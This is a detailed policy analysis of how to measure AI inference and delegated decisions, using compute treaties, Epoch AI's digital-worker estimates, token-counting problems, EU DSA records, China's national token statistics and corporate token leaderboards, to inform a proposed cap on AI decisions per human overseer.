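The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same purpose as Aguirre's limits but barely restricts inference on existing models. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Inspectors would check that chips are running existing models and not training new ones. The coalition's technical body could limit chip speeds, but only to help inspectors tell permitted inference from training and other prohibited work. It could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does.

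Scher and colleagues avoid broader controls on inference because these would be more invasive. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference, governments have to control inference as well as training. Concern about inference has since grown. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project considers barring AI companies from using a model in their research until at least nine months after it finished training.

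The treaty might increase delegation even while it held back new abilities, since companies could use their former training chips to serve customers. It would limit total inference mainly indirectly, because the coalition's council could cap annual AI chip production to prevent stockpiling. The treaty would also create a register of chip clusters, which countries would update at least every 90 days. A regulator of delegation could use that register, but clusters of 16 H100s or fewer would be missing from it. Sixteen H100s running the 100-billion-parameter model could make up to 137,000 decisions a day, which would take 137 people to oversee if each handled 1,000.

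The AI Futures Project would go further and require companies to run inference for customers. Its example is a rule that frontier companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outsiders and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. If the minimum for customers were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause on new models, and companies would have to idle any compute that customers didn't use.

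In the decision identity, this policy can raise the share of compute that serves decisions. With the same assumptions as before, a company whose chips can perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s could serve up to about 350 million decisions a day if it devoted 40% of its chips to customers, and up to about 600 million if it devoted 70%. Customers would have to want the extra capacity, but a company that is not allowed to use that capacity for research has a strong reason to cut prices, and lower prices would probably lead firms to automate more work.

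A government could combine this rule with a per-overseer cap, because the rule applies to companies that sell AI and the cap applies to organisations that use it. However, customers who had reached their caps couldn't buy the extra inference, so some chips would stand idle. The AI Futures Project's enforcement plan might still help a regulator of delegation. Auditors inside the companies would check that compute reported as serving customers was actually used for that, which would give the regulator a measured upper limit for the share in the identity.

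The AI Futures Project calls its ideas tentative. It warns that companies could generate training data in advance and would keep making inference more efficient. Greater efficiency would also let AI make more decisions with the same compute. Another weakness is that a fixed percentage slows progress most while models are still relatively weak, when a delay is less valuable.

### Algorithmic progress and privacy

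Aguirre expects his limits to become harder to maintain. He cites research finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, he writes, a computation limit wouldn't be useful for long. After five years, 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve about what 10²⁷ does today, so a regulator would have to cut the limit a hundredfold to hold capability steady. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit. Scher and colleagues, who assume a factor of 3 each year, conclude that a treaty must also restrict research into better algorithms.

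Hardware also improves, and by Aguirre's figures the same computing performance costs about 30% less each year, which would make it about 35 times cheaper after a decade. The limits would then cover ever smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually single chips. A per-overseer cap would have to cover single chips from the start, because one H100 can already use several overseers' daily allowances.

Aguirre doubts that limiting compute would be enough on its own. He calls compute a "somewhat blunt tool", a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks the limit would probably fail to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it were quite low, so he also proposes liability and licensing. He accepts that computation might one day become largely irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate capabilities or risks directly.

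Aguirre concedes that people will object to the monitoring on privacy grounds, however few companies it affects. He replies that the governor could receive usage data without access to the models or customers' data, and that anyone could inspect the monitoring software to confirm this. Only large clusters would need it, so most people who buy computers would notice little. He admits that at the national level the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation, but he considers that much safer than governments merging with AI companies and nationalising the most powerful AI itself.

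This reply depends largely on how high Aguirre's limits are. A per-overseer cap would also apply to a clinic that used a few chips' worth of inference, and the regulator would need to know who the clinic's overseers were. Nobody can learn about a patient's illness from a total in FLOP. But if the cap is meant to cover treatment decisions and not letter drafting, someone has to look at what the clinic's system was doing.

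## Epoch AI's conversion of compute into digital workers

A limit in FLOP/s or a yearly total in FLOP doesn't show how much work an AI system does. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to convert computation into labour. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that its models can already do, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI was interested in economic growth, because companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, which no country can do with its population. With a reliable conversion, a regulator could also set a per-overseer cap of, say, ten digital workers for each accountable human, and then work out how many tokens or FLOP that allows.

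### From chips to workers

The calculation starts with OpenAI's chips, which Epoch AI estimated to be equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. About 44% of that capacity, or 480,000 H100s, went to inference. Epoch AI assumed that these chips run at 5% to 30% of their peak speed. That gives around 10²⁵ FLOP a day, which is about the EU's threshold for the total compute used to train a model.

GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP, so the daily budget is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI checked this against usage: ChatGPT sent perhaps 4 billion messages a day, or 16 trillion tokens if messages averaged 4,000 tokens each. Customers who connect their own software to the model added perhaps a quarter as many tokens, for a total of 20 trillion.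 Combining the two methods gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI next had to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, but only if one of GPT-5's tokens is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers.

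This is why the article contains both 7 million and tens of millions. The median of 7 million combines the two approaches, but it is very close to the logarithmic midpoint of the METR-based range, 7.6 million. The comparison with human thought seems mainly to raise the upper end of the interval.

Another figure in the article doesn't fit the median estimate of 7 million. If the human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, OpenAI's inference budget equals only about 100,000 brains, which Epoch AI says is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But the median is only 70 times as large. A factor of 500 would match an estimate of 50 million, so the sentence may come from an earlier version of the calculation. The brain comparison also assumes that people work 24 hours a day. With eight-hour days, the budget would equal about 350,000 people.

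Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million people, because its models can't do many of the tasks in those jobs, however much compute they use. The estimate also counts tokens that aren't used to make decisions, such as those ChatGPT generates when it explains a poem to a student.

### The inference budget

Later data support the estimate of how many chips OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those dates implies about 1.2 million in September 2025, close to the 1.1 million used in the digital-worker estimate.

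The share of compute that goes to inference is less stable. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, but research took more in 2024. If half of its chips served users in December 2025, that half was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, and the same method would give nearly 13 million digital workers instead of 7 million. Part of any such increase could come from OpenAI moving chips from research to inference, even if what customers delegate per chip did not change.

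Outsiders know less about other developers' compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 1 million to 2.5 million because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute a developer uses, whether it owns or rents the chips. Including rented chips is the right choice for measuring delegation because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware.

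Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A regulator who metered only these three companies would miss any inference run on the remaining three-quarters.

### How many tokens a chip can process

The digital-worker estimate uses a single figure for FLOP per token. In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled inference in more detail for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, running on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. Arithmetic speed limits how fast the chips process prompts, and memory speed limits how fast they generate output. Providers can overlap these stages by using idle arithmetic units to process the next customers' prompts during generation. They also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead and the large model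 to check them, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

The number of tokens that the chips can write depends heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

With the same chips and model, the number of tokens written varies 40-fold, while the last column, which is calculated from the other two, varies less than threefold. A token count that includes input tracks chip use much better than one that covers only output. The totals also support Epoch AI's earlier assumption that chips run at 5% to 30% of their peak speed, since they correspond to between 10% and 27% of peak when attention is left out.

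Caching, the reuse of stored results, also weakens the link between tokens and compute. Epoch AI modelled single requests, but an agent typically sends its entire history back to the model at every step. With caching, a meter might record a million input tokens when the model has newly processed only a few thousand, although the chips still have to keep the stored results in memory and fetch them.

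The difference between reading and writing also weakens the 2025 estimate. Epoch AI described the 19 trillion as tokens that GPT-5 generates, and found the figure plausible because Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 32 trillion a day. By 2026, Epoch AI thought Google's totals very likely included input. If Google's models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, as Epoch AI then assumed, they wrote only about 3.5 trillion a day in July 2025. Google's total is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's models wrote 19 trillion.

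### Tokens in a day's work

The number of tokens in a day's work is even less certain. The forum post on AI's energy use originally assumed about 140 million tokens in its benchmark for an eight-hour human workday. A commenter pointed to an analysis firm's spending on real tasks, such as building financial models. Eight hours of such work cost $7 to $30, or 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. The commenter suggested 15 million as a central estimate, and the post's author cut the figure to around 10 million.

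The gap comes partly from the kind of evidence used. The benchmark results that the author still uses as a warning show how many tokens an agent was allowed to use, which may be far more than it needed. The firm's spending reflects tasks that are fairly easy to divide into steps and check, and the firm has a reason to save money. Work that requires more judgment could take many more tokens. The commenter also inferred the token count from an assumed price. At the $5 per million tokens that the post originally assumed, the same $7 to $30 would buy only 1.4 to 6 million. The lower price is realistic for agents because most of their input is cached, and providers charge much less for cached tokens.

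Most of those 15 million tokens are text that the agent reads repeatedly. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, studied how 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains used coding agents. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens to the model as it received back. At that ratio, the model would have written fewer than 40,000 of the 15 million tokens in a day's work, far below the 240,000 that Epoch AI attributes to a person thinking.

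With OpenAI's total held at 19 trillion tokens, these assumptions lead to very different numbers of workers. They also change what a cap of 50 million tokens a day would allow one overseer:

| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per day | Digital workers at OpenAI | Digital workers per overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million | 208 |
| METR tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million | 63 |
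| METR tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million | 6 |
| Spending on analyst tasks | 15 million | 1.3 million | 3 |
| Forum post's original assumption | 140 million | 140,000 | 0.4 |

The last two rows include input tokens and the first doesn't, so part of the 580-fold range comes from counting different things. A regulator could remove that part by defining which tokens count, but the rest would remain. A regulator who wanted to allow ten digital workers per overseer could still use METR's tasks alone to defend a daily cap of either 8 million or 80 million tokens.

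The same uncertainty makes growth in token use hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens AI providers process has been growing about tenfold a year. The amount of work AI does would grow at the same rate only if the number of tokens per task stayed constant. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that a coding agent uses about 1,200 times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot does in a conversation about code, so a move from chatbots to agents could produce the same growth in tokens with far fewer additional tasks. This is a reason for caution about national totals such as China's.

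### The same task, run again

Token use varies even when the same agent repeats the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each of eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. The extra tokens didn't reliably improve the results. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate cost, and in the expensive runs the models more often went back to view and edit the same files.

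Token use also varied widely in other experiments. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, collected 11,712 agent runs on 240 tasks and reported that token use for one task can differ by more than a factor of ten. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, ran Anthropic's agent Claude Code ten times on each version of 33 tasks. In almost one run in ten, token use was more than 50% above or below the median of its group. Agents working on cleaner code used only 7% to 8% fewer tokens, so the quality of the existing code mattered much less than chance.

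Random variation of this kind mostly averages out over many decisions, which makes it less of a problem for a per-overseer cap. If the standard deviation between runs is as large as the mean, the average over 1,000 independent decisions has a standard error of only about 3% of the mean. An overseer who handles ten large tasks a day would notice the variation much more, and might reach the limit in the middle of one. Forecasts could help. Ouyang and colleagues developed a method that updates its estimate as an agent works. When they replayed recorded runs, it used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting as many runs finish.

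Systematic differences in token use don't average out. On the software problems, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap persisted on problems that every model solved, so a firm could do more work under a token cap by choosing a model that uses fewer tokens. The difficulty of a task for humans was also a poor predictor of token use. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

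Differences between people are even larger. Agarwal and colleagues grouped engineers' weeks by the number of commits, which are saved changes to a program. Within each group, weeks at the 90th percentile of token use consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as weeks at the 10th. When an engineer's token use doubled, commits rose by only about 10%. Much of the work doesn't show up in commits, and technical staff told the company that they also used agents for analysis, research and planning. But a regulator who saw only the token count would still have trouble telling a productive week from a wasteful one.

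The amount of text in a token can also change. Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* reports that Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. According to Anthropic, the same text could produce up to 35% more tokens. A firm could exceed a token cap after such an update without delegating anything new to AI.

### Records that count decisions

Online platforms in the EU already report many decisions individually. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes or restricts content must send the user a statement of reasons and submit it to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, submitted by 367 active platforms. This is about 21 million decisions a day. Platforms marked 43% of them, or about 9 million a day, as fully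 automated. If one person could answer for 1,000 decisions a day, the fully automated ones would need about 9,000 overseers.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that each published statement names the platform and records the facts behind the decision and whether it was automated. A regulator could therefore count each company's automated decisions without estimating tokens or FLOP. To apply a per-overseer cap, the regulator would only need each platform to also report how many people answer for those decisions.

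The accuracy of the counts depends on the platforms' reporting. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the summary reports that eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as non-automated, although it made them almost instantly. YouTube reported about 30 million own-initiative actions under its terms of service, but only 170,000 appeared in the database.

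YouTube's two figures differ by a factor of about 180, which is as large as many of the errors in converting tokens to work. But Trujillo and colleagues found this error by comparing two public sources, and the Commission can ask YouTube to explain it. YouTube's two totals for its advertisements differed by less than 2%, so accurate counts are possible at this scale.

Counting decisions also doesn't measure how much each one matters. According to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a few marketplaces account for most of the volume, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings in some months. A removed listing for a phone case counts as much as a removed news video. The database omits decisions to leave content alone. If software checks 100 posts and removes one, it has made 100 decisions, but the platform submits only one statement.

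AI companies can count what agents do by counting their tool calls, in which the model asks a program to do something such as edit a file or send a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' software. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a human involved is probably below 73%.

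About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Measuring compute doesn't help identify them, because an email can take far fewer tokens than a harmless edit to a long program. A regulator who cared most about irreversible actions would do better to count them directly.

The study also shows how much supervision can change while token use stays the same. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It advises governments against requiring approval for every action, and argues that people need to be able to intervene.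 Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in light rules, but its evidence is a good reason not to measure oversight by the number of approvals.

An agent may make dozens of tool calls to fix one bug, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session. It therefore can't tell from a count of tool calls how many tasks they belong to or how many agents a single person is watching.

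### Compute per decision

The moderation database and Anthropic's study concern very different amounts of computation. A platform might check posts with a 100-million-parameter classifier, a model that only sorts content into categories. The classifier would need 2 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for a 100-token post. Trivedi and Schmitt, drawing on earlier research, say an agent uses an average of about 4 million tokens on a SWE-bench problem. If the agent's model has 100 billion active parameters, that takes up to 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

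The earlier example of 50,000 tokens per decision lies between these two. Ouyang and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-5.4 used a similar number, 50,600 on average, to answer a question from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Questions about long documents took 771,200.

| Decision | Tokens | FLOP | Decisions a day under a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP | Decisions a day under a cap of 50 million tokens |
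|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier checks a post | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 500 million | 500,000 |
| Agent, earlier example | 50,000 | 10¹⁶ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent fixes a software problem | 4 million | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 12 | 12 |

The agents therefore use about six to seven and a half orders of magnitude more compute than the classifier. Caching would narrow this range slightly. If nine-tenths of the coding agent's tokens were cached and needed no new computation, it would use 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, still 4 million times as much as the classifier. The agents use between two and a half and four and a half orders of magnitude more tokens than the classifier. A token cap would therefore treat them more evenly than a compute cap, but it would still let one person be responsible for half a million moderation decisions a day.

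With such a classifier, all 9 million fully automated decisions that platforms report each day would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is less than a quarter of what the coding agent uses on one problem, and about 1/55 of one overseer's daily allowance. Platforms also use larger models, examine images and video, and check many posts that they leave up. But even if the same classifier checked 1,000 posts for every one removed, 18 overseers' daily allowances would be enough for every platform in the database.

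Lowering the cap wouldn't solve this. To hold an overseer to 1,000 classifier decisions a day, a regulator would have to cut the allowance to 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. An agent with 100 billion active parameters could then process 100 tokens a day, or about 75 words.

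## China's national token count

Epoch AI had to infer OpenAI's daily token use from the company's chips and users, but China's government publishes a figure for the whole country. That figure passed 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. If each overseer covered 50 million tokens a day, as in the earlier example, that volume would require 10 million overseers. Whether the figure is meaningful depends on what the government counts, which it doesn't appear to have explained.

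### From 100 billion to 500 trillion

The figures come from the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of China's data policy. Its head, Liu Liehong, announced the March 2026 figure at a government press conference and compared it with early 2024 (People's Daily, 2026). *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) reports the official figures for 2025. *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (Xinhua, 2026) attributes the June figure to the Administration.

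| Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 billion |
| Early 2025 | Just over 1 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion |

No newer national figure seems to have appeared since. On 17 November 2026, Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave 500 trillion as the latest number.

The Administration's survey report put the 2025 total at about 21,100 trillion tokens, according to Liu and Liu's report for state television, *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (2026). That averages 58 trillion a day. If daily use had grown at a constant percentage rate from 1 trillion to 100 trillion, the total would have been about 8,000 trillion. Either most of the growth came early in the year, or the daily and annual figures measure different things.

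Officials publish the count to promote an industry rather than limit it. *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026), a Jamestown Foundation article, reports that in March 2026 the Administration gave tokens an official Chinese name, *ciyuan*, and Liu described them as "settlement units" that companies can measure, price and trade. Beijing has since opened a "token factory", a data centre that sells tokens instead of renting out chips, and Anhui province encourages banks to offer token loans. A generous count makes a company or a city look successful, whereas firms under a per-overseer cap would want the count to be as low as possible.

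### What the total might include

TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) points out that the national figure measures how much the models process, not how many people use them. The forms in the National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for its annual survey, have no line for tokens, so it is unclear how the survey report arrived at its total. Firms that sell data services do have to report how many times a week their general-purpose models are used. That is closer to a count of decisions, although one use could be a short question or a day of programming.

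Cloud companies may count both the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Tencent Cloud's *Glossary*, for example, adds the two together in its limit on tokens per minute. If the national figure also includes both, most of it is probably input, because coding agents can read hundreds of tokens for every one they write.

Much of that input may be cached. Suppose an agent works through 20 steps, and at each step adds 2,500 tokens to its history and sends the whole history to the model. The model receives 525,000 tokens, but only 50,000 of them are new. A count that includes cached tokens is therefore more than ten times as high as one that leaves them out.

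The total may also include the tokens that developers use for their own research, testing and training data.

The same token can also appear in several companies' records. OpenRouter, for example, is a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models. When a firm uses a model through it, OpenRouter, the model's developer and the cloud provider may each record the tokens. Adding up their reports would then count the same tokens three times.

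Exports make it unclear which country should count a token. China Daily's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) describes a designer in Southeast Asia who edits a photo with an AI tool that runs on servers in China. China could count those tokens as production, and the designer's country could count them as consumption. A Beijing official told Xinhua that more than half of the national token calls were made in Beijing, but this might mean that the users, the servers or the companies' headquarters were there.

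### ByteDance, Google and revenue

The best analysis of these problems is *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它*, which the Chinese business site Huxiu published in August 2026. It compares two figures that Google gave at the same conference. Google's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, processed about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day. Across all its products, Google processed 3,200 trillion tokens a month, or 107 trillion a day. The count for all products is almost four times the API count.

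ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, reported 180 trillion tokens a day. If that is a broad count, ByteDance processes about 1.7 times as many tokens as Google. The figure is almost seven times the count for Google's API alone. Huxiu also doubts that ByteDance has 36% of the national total, because the remaining 64% would have to cover Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, the telecom companies and developers such as DeepSeek.

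Revenue makes the comparison stranger:

| Company | What the token figure covers | Tokens a day | Annualised revenue, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API only, in April | 22 trillion | Over $40 billion |
| ByteDance | Unclear | 180 trillion | About $4 billion, from AI models |

OpenAI's revenue divided by its token count is about 80 times ByteDance's, but this exaggerates the gap because OpenAI's revenue includes ChatGPT subscriptions while its token count excludes ChatGPT conversations. Huxiu suggests that part of the difference is real, because American developers sell fast responses at high prices while Chinese developers sell large volumes cheaply.

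Tokens and revenue can also grow at very different rates within one company. The Chinese developer MiniMax processed 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January, while its annualised revenue rose only about fivefold between February and August. The company earned roughly three-quarters less per token. Prices might have fallen, or customers might have needed more tokens for the same work.

### The same text in different tokens

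Even companies with identical counting rules would count in different units, because each developer chooses how its models split text. A common method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. After tens of thousands of rounds, common words are single tokens and rare words are still in pieces. The result depends on the sample and on when the developer stops, so one model may process "refunding" as a single token and another as two. A tokenizer built mostly from English text also tends to split other languages into more pieces.

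Anthropic's new tokenizer for Opus 4.7 could turn the same text into up to 35% more tokens. If every model in China used 35% more tokens for the same text, the national total would rise from 500 trillion to 675 trillion without anyone writing or reading an extra word. Token counts for images and video also depend on the resolution and on how the model divides the picture.

### More than three times as many tokens in one quarter

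Daily token use in China rose by 40% in the first quarter of 2026 and then by about 260% in the second. Three things could have contributed:

growth in tokens = growth in tasks × growth in tokens per task × change in what the count covers

The product has to equal about 3.6. A wider count alone could explain the whole increase, because switching from Google's narrow definition to its broad one would raise a count by more than that. There is no direct evidence that the Administration changed its method, but it hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't rule out a change.

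Longer agent runs could also account for the whole increase. The Jamestown article cites an estimate from the Chinese financial group CITIC that an agent uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot does in a session. Suppose chatbots handled every task in March and the number of tasks then stayed the same. If agents took over 2.6% of the tasks and used 100 times as many tokens on each, total use would rise 3.6-fold. If agents used only 10 times as many, they would have to take over 29% of the tasks to produce the same rise.

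Runs probably did get longer. Early in 2026, many people in China began to run the open-source agent OpenClaw continuously. Falling prices also encourage longer runs. According to Bain analysts cited in Fortune, the cost of tokens halved during 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, which implies that total spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

Some of the growth is clearly additional business. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026) describes a data services company in Guizhou whose daily token use rose from just under 3 billion in January to nearly 12 billion in April, while its orders rose from just under 70,000 to over 280,000. That is about 43,000 tokens per order in both months, so tokens accurately measured the growth of this company's business. But token counts work best for a firm that sells the same service repeatedly, and an order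 isn't necessarily a decision that AI made.

The national figure combines many such services, whose uses differ widely. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, says 100 tokens are enough for a short factual question. At that rate, 500 trillion tokens a day would cover 5 trillion questions. The same tokens would cover about 12 billion orders at the Guizhou company's rate, or 125 million software fixes at 4 million tokens each. Using Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens for a day of human thought, they would equal a day of thought by 2.1 billion people, which is more than China's population.

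The second-quarter increase is therefore weak evidence about the number of decisions. A shift from chatbots to agents would still matter, because an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft. But under a cap of 50 million tokens per overseer, China would have needed 2.8 million overseers in March and 10 million in June, even if only the statistics had changed.

### Tokens and kilowatt-hours

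Supporters of token statistics compare them to electricity metering. A July 2026 NPR article argues that AI use leaves a record in tokens, so economists can follow its spread almost in real time without relying on surveys. Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu analysed 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026, about 2% of global use. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into an index of AI consumption. Shares that moved most closely with the index later outperformed those that moved least closely with it by about 0.64 percentage points a week.

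This supports the use of tokens to study trends. The economists work with growth rates, so an error that stays the same from week to week cancels out. A legal limit depends on the token count itself, which still contains the error. The growth rates have other problems, because OpenRouter's customers tend to be heavy users who shop around for low prices. Huxiu reported that a trial of one model from the Chinese developer Zhipu used more than 23 trillion tokens in under a week, a fifth of OpenRouter's total at the time.

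*Photons = Tokens* argues that the comparison with energy is "not metaphorical", since producing a token is a physical process that consumes electricity. But a kilowatt-hour is always 3.6 million joules, while the electricity used per token varies. A token from a model with 1 trillion active parameters takes 200 times as much arithmetic as one from a model with 5 billion.

The amount of work a chip can do also depends on the software. Yicai describes a Chinese system that assigns reading and writing to separate groups of chips, which lets the same hardware handle 75% more requests.

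China's electricity data support the same conclusion. By September 2026, internet data services had used over 40% more electricity than in the same period of 2025, according to National Business Daily's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). Daily token use had grown fivefold in the first half of the year alone. The comparison is rough because data centres do a lot besides AI. Still, electricity per token has probably fallen a lot, unless the count became much broader.

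Tokens are most like metered electricity on a single provider's bill for a single model, where a million tokens this month is much the same as a million last month. Even then, the bill shows how many tokens were used but not how much the AI decided, just as an electricity bill doesn't show how many meals a household cooked.

### What a legal definition would have to fix

The Jamestown article reports that state-backed token standards are under discussion in China and expects them to become benchmarks for government purchasing. A standard for trade could let each seller define its own token, as long as buyers knew the definition. For a cap, the law would have to settle at least these points:

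- **Unit of text:** The regulator could recount all text with one reference tokenizer, or avoid tokenizers by counting bytes. Images, sound and video would need conversion rates.
- **Input and output:** The law would have to specify whether each counts in full, and whether output includes reasoning tokens that the customer never sees.
- **Cached tokens:** They could count in full, at a discount or not at all.
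- **Internal use:** Developers would need to know whether research, testing and training data count, or only work for customers.
- **Calls through several companies:** One of them has to report each token. For a per-overseer cap, the natural choice is the organisation that uses the result, since its overseer answers for it.
- **Location:** A token could count where the server is, where the user is, or where the responsible organisation is.
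- **Period:** A daily limit restricts short bursts of work more tightly than a monthly average does.

A regulator would also have to settle these details before setting the limit. Under a limit of 50 million tokens a day, one overseer could answer for 1,000 runs of the 20-step agent if cached tokens didn't count, but only 95 if they counted in full.

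## Company token leaderboards and budgets

China's national total doesn't show who used the tokens. Several large companies counted each employee's tokens in 2026, first to encourage AI use and later to control its cost. Hardly any of them wanted to limit how much AI decides, but their experience is the closest thing yet to a trial of counting tokens per person.

The best-known count was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 23.5 million per employee per day. The top user averaged 9.4 billion a day, about 400 times the average.

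Amazon had KiroRank, which scored employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Gergely Orosz describes similar tools at Microsoft and Salesforce in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Salesforce showed engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two coding tools and let them look up what any colleague had spent.

### How employees inflated their counts

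A Microsoft engineer told Orosz that they asked an AI questions the documentation already answered and had it prototype features nobody meant to build. The engineer did this to avoid looking like someone who uses too little AI, not to top the ranking. Salesforce developers had agents build products unrelated to their work, and many checked their colleagues' spending to stay slightly above average.

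Amazon employees used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary tasks, according to *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (Ars Technica, 2026). The company had told them that token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews. But *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees worried that managers watched the counts anyway. One admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated after managers told them they weren't using AI enough.

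Claudeonomics closed in April, two days after the news site The Information revealed it. Its creators blamed the leak of its data, and Meta said it hadn't asked them to close it. Amazon shut KiroRank on 29 May. The company officially announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of getting people to use AI, according to 404 Media. But a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, told employees that it had raised costs because people padded their token counts, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was a beta version that only some employees used.

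Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Many other organisations still count tokens. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) reports that 58% of survey respondents said their organisation measures AI's impact by token use, and 57% called this an ineffective way to gauge real value.

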